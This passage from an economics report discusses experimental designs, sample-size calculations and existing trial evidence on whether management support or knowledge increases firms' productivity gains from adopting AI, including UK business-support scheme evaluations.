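If the letters stand for each group's average output, the interaction effect is (D − B) − (C − A). Random assignment should make firms' money, data and ambition about equal across the four groups, so a difference in gains would have to come from the support.

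This experiment would be hard to run well. Researchers can't stop firms in groups A and B from using a chatbot, so "AI support" has to be something firms would not otherwise have, such as a system installed for them and connected to their records. The management support should come first and cover ordinary routines. If it included advice on AI, group B would start buying AI and the groups would differ less. Researchers would also need to follow the firms for several years, because productivity may fall before it rises, and keep firms that close in the data.

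#### How many firms would it need?

Let N be the number of firms, split equally between the four groups, and let s be the standard deviation of productivity after allowing for known differences such as size and sector. AI's average effect compares the half of the firms with AI support with the other half:

standard error of the average effect = √(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)) = 2s/√N.

The interaction effect combines four averages, each based on only a quarter of the firms:

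standard error of the interaction effect = √(4 × s²/(N/4)) = 4s/√N.

The standard error of the interaction effect is twice that of AI's average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction effect as large as the average effect takes 2² = 4 times as many firms as detecting the average effect itself. If the interaction effect is half as large, it takes (2 × 2)² = 16 times as many.

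In the European data, the standard deviation of log labour productivity was 1.10. The controls in the main regression explained about 55% of the variation, which leaves s = 1.10 × √0.45 ≈ 0.74. For an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If AI raises productivity by 4% on average, detecting just that average effect takes (2.8 × 2 × 0.74 / 0.04)², or roughly 10,700 firms. Researchers could manage with fewer firms by comparing each firm with its own past, so the last column of the next table assumes that this reduces s to 0.30.

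| AI's effect without and with management support | Interaction effect relative to average effect | Firms needed if s = 0.74 | Firms needed if s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 5% | Half | 171,000 | 28,000 |
| 2% and 6% | Equal | 43,000 | 7,100 |
| 0% and 8% | Double | 10,700 | 1,800 |

The bottom row shows the result we would expect if management support were a precondition for gains from AI. Detecting that result takes no more firms than detecting AI's average effect. A trial with a few thousand firms could therefore test whether AI brings no gain without better management, but it would probably be too small to detect the more plausible result, that better management increases the gains somewhat.

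These figures assume that every firm uses the support it gets. Suppose the offer of AI raises the share of firms using it from 35% to 85%, and only half the firms offered management support change how they work. The measured interaction effect would be about a quarter of its true size (0.5 × 0.5), and every number in the table would be 16 times as large. A trial of 28,000 firms could then detect the effect only if better management were a precondition for gaining from AI.

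The problem is worse over longer periods. Innovation Growth Lab's *Seeds and saplings* (2026), an evaluation of British business support schemes, found that firms' results over four or five years varied much more than the interim data used to plan the trials had suggested. It recommends concentrating on early results that later success depends on. This is risky with AI because of the J-curve, in which productivity can fall after adoption before it rises.

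A cheaper option is to run the experiment inside one large company. An insurer with hundreds of branches could randomly choose which get an AI system and which get help with their routines, then count the claims each branch settles per hour. The branches would do similar work and keep their accounts the same way, so s would be smaller. The experiment would show a causal effect, though the result might not apply to other companies.

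### Trials that change management or knowledge

Experiments have improved firms' management, though without AI. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms, while the comparison plants received only an initial diagnosis. The consultants introduced routines for tracking quality, managing stock and maintaining machines. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the help had opened more plants. Only 17 firms took part, but the effect was large and the researchers collected data from the plants every week.

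The Indian experiment shows that a firm can change its management and that doing so can raise productivity. It estimates the effect of better management without AI, which is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) in the notation above. These plants could later gain more from AI, or less if the consultants had already removed the waste that AI would have found.

#### The start-up experiment

The trial closest to the question, in *Mapping AI into Production*, involved 515 start-ups in an online programme for founders that the business school INSEAD ran in late 2025. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every start-up received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, reports that 255 start-ups attended workshops about companies that had reorganised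 around AI, including one that had automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments. The other 260 attended workshops on ordinary entrepreneurship, such as describing their target customers.

| Outcome | Start-ups shown how others had reorganised, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (2.7 extra uses) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
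| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The trial estimates Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), where the second index stands for knowledge of AI's uses instead of management. It has no groups without AI, so strictly it doesn't measure an interaction effect. But case studies about AI would probably do little for a founder without AI, so most of the effect is probably a larger gain from AI. The trial is the best causal evidence so far that leaders' knowledge affects how much their firms gain from the same tools. The workshops didn't change targets, promotions or staff education, so the trial provides no evidence about those.

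The revenue figure from *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) needs cautious interpretation. Revenue was a secondary outcome in the study's registered plans. The main outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of progress and survival after six months. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a fairly small number of successful start-ups may account for much of the difference. Small trials with such variable outcomes can detect only large effects, and the effects they detect tend to be overestimates.

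The evidence on productivity is weaker still. The researchers conclude that start-ups grew without needing proportionally more labour or capital. But the registration defines demand for labour and capital as the hiring founders expected to do and the investment they expected to need. A founder who has just heard how one manager with AI replaced an engineering team may plan to raise less money than the company turns out to need, and ten weeks is too short to show whether that happened.

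Buteau also estimates that each extra use for AI raised revenue by 26%. This adds little, because 2.7 extra uses at 26% each multiply revenue by 1.26^2.7 ≈ 1.9, the difference we already had. The calculation assumes that the workshops affected revenue only through the number of uses, but they may also have led founders to charge more or to drop a bad product.

The workshops both informed founders and encouraged them to use AI, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that founders in an AI programme were also unusually keen, and that the median start-up had four people. A team that small can change how it works over a weekend. A hospital or a car-parts maker might agree with the same case studies but need two years and several rounds of negotiation to act on them.

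The gains at the top do not show that AI helps strong firms most, because a start-up among the top tenth after ten weeks may have started in the middle. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by thinkingaides written with AI assistance, reports that the workshops did not help founders with technical backgrounds or better-established start-ups more than others. If so, knowledge of AI's uses could partly make up for a lack of technical skill. However, a trial of this size would probably detect only large differences between such groups.

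### What public schemes have measured

Governments already pay for management training and technology advice on a large scale. Evaluations of these programmes cover thousands of ordinary firms, but they mostly concern digital technology in general rather than AI.

| UK scheme | Support | Technology adoption | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to Grow: Management | 12-week management course and mentoring | Leaders more confident about digital technology | No significant effect by March 2023 |
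| Made Smarter Adoption | Advice, leadership training and grants for manufacturers | Higher, according to firms | No significant effect in the stricter analysis |
| GrowthAccelerator | Management training and coaching | Not a main outcome | No significant difference in turnover per employee |
| Grow with AI (London) | Events, or a caseworker and a voucher | More activity towards adoption | Sample too small to estimate |

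#### Satisfied managers, uncertain results

Help to Grow: Management taught 9,847 leaders of small and medium-sized firms between 2021 and 2025, charging each £750. In Ipsos' *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2026), 92% of those who finished said the course had improved leadership and management at their firm, and about three-quarters reported more efficient operations. They were also more confident about using data and digital technology than similar leaders outside the scheme. These are opinions, and people who have spent 50 hours on a course have some reason to think well of it. In the survey, 37% said they had taken on more staff because of the course, but official records showed no significant effect on employment, turnover or productivity.

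The records ended in March 2023, less than two years after the first courses, and Ipsos notes that such effects usually take at least five years to appear. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that the course failed. Ipsos' *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2025) explains that the evaluators planned to reduce selection bias by comparing firms that joined early with firms that joined later. Both groups wanted the course, so differences in keenness bias the comparison less, but the timing may still bias it because a leader may choose to join when the firm is in trouble or about to expand.

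The only benefit Ipsos found in the records was that firms whose leaders finished the course were 1.3 percentage points more likely to stay in business than firms whose leaders withdrew. Ipsos calls this strong evidence that the course helped firms survive, but the result was just short of significance at the 5% level. Some leaders may also have withdrawn because their firms were already failing, which would create a gap in survival even if the course had no effect.

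#### Estimates that shrink in fairer comparisons

Made Smarter Adoption is closer to AI because it helps small manufacturers introduce technology such as robots and data-collection systems. An evaluation of its pilot compared participants with other manufacturers of similar size, sector and region, and estimated that the scheme raised turnover by 6.5% and employment by 3.9%. Barrett (2025), in *Made Smarter Adoption Programme Final Impact Evaluation*, compared participants with firms that had applied but gone no further than a first discussion. Under this stricter comparison, the effects on turnover, employment and productivity were no longer significant.

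Part of the change may come from newer data, but selection probably explains some of it. Firms that applied for help with technology were probably more ambitious to begin with. The scheme still seems to have increased adoption. 78% of participants said they introduced digital technology afterwards, and participants adopted more than firms that dropped out early. But the scheme combined leadership training with advice and grants of up to £20,000, so the evaluation can't show whether the training contributed.

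The GrowthAccelerator scheme shows how much selection can matter. Innovation Growth Lab found that participants generated £1.1 million more turnover over four years than apparently similar firms. But experts had picked the participants for their potential, and the experts' scores predicted which firms would grow fast. A randomised trial of 546 businesses within the scheme tested whether adding one-to-one coaching to management training helped. The businesses with coaching had slightly worse results, but the difference was not significant and the trial could have detected only very large effects.

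A trial of innovation vouchers in the same evaluation gives both kinds of estimate. Businesses that took part in the trial generated £478,000 more turnover over five years than similar businesses that did not. But businesses that won a voucher by lottery generated only £114,000 more than those that lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the £478,000 may therefore be due to the kind of business that applies, rather than to the vouchers. The vouchers paid for innovation rather than management, but the same kind of business probably signs up for AI courses.

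Grow with AI, a London scheme, tested ways of supporting AI adoption in shops, restaurants and hotels. Some firms could attend events to meet suppliers, some got a caseworker and a voucher, and the rest received only written information. *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation*, by Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha, reports that both supported groups did more towards adopting AI, but too few firms joined the trial for a reliable estimate. The firms that most need help with AI may also be the hardest to recruit.

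### Trials under way

Recruiting firms for randomised trials is difficult but possible. Between 2018 and 2022, Britain funded 17 randomised trials of ways to spread digital technology and management practices among small firms, according to the UK government's *Business Basics Programme* (2024). Newer trials focus on AI. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez et al., 2025) describes a trial of a series of AI workshops for small Czech firms, due to end in February 2026. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou et al., 2025) describes a trial of support for small British firms that runs until the end of December 2026. The researchers will measure how many AI tools each firm uses and what share of its employees use them.

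These trials should show whether support increases AI use, but they test the support only as a whole. If firms in the Czech workshops become more productive, the workshops may have led them to adopt AI, helped them use it better, or improved the business in some other way.

*Why Don't Small Firms Adopt Analytics?* proposes a trial with 200 to 250 independent shops in rural America. It argues that existing studies of rich countries document which firms adopt but can't identify which barriers hold the others back. Random assignment would help identify those barriers, but the sample is small for studying productivity. With 225 shops and s at 0.30, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of at least about 11% and an interaction effect of at least about 22%. Both thresholds are far larger than most estimates of AI's effect on a whole firm.

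Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Adoption in SMEs* describes the trial design closest to the ideal. Every firm attends a half-day workshop and makes a plan for using AI, and some firms also receive generative AI tools or help carrying out the plan. Comparing the two kinds of support would show which one firms lacked more. The trial would also need a group that receives both to show whether each makes the other more effective.
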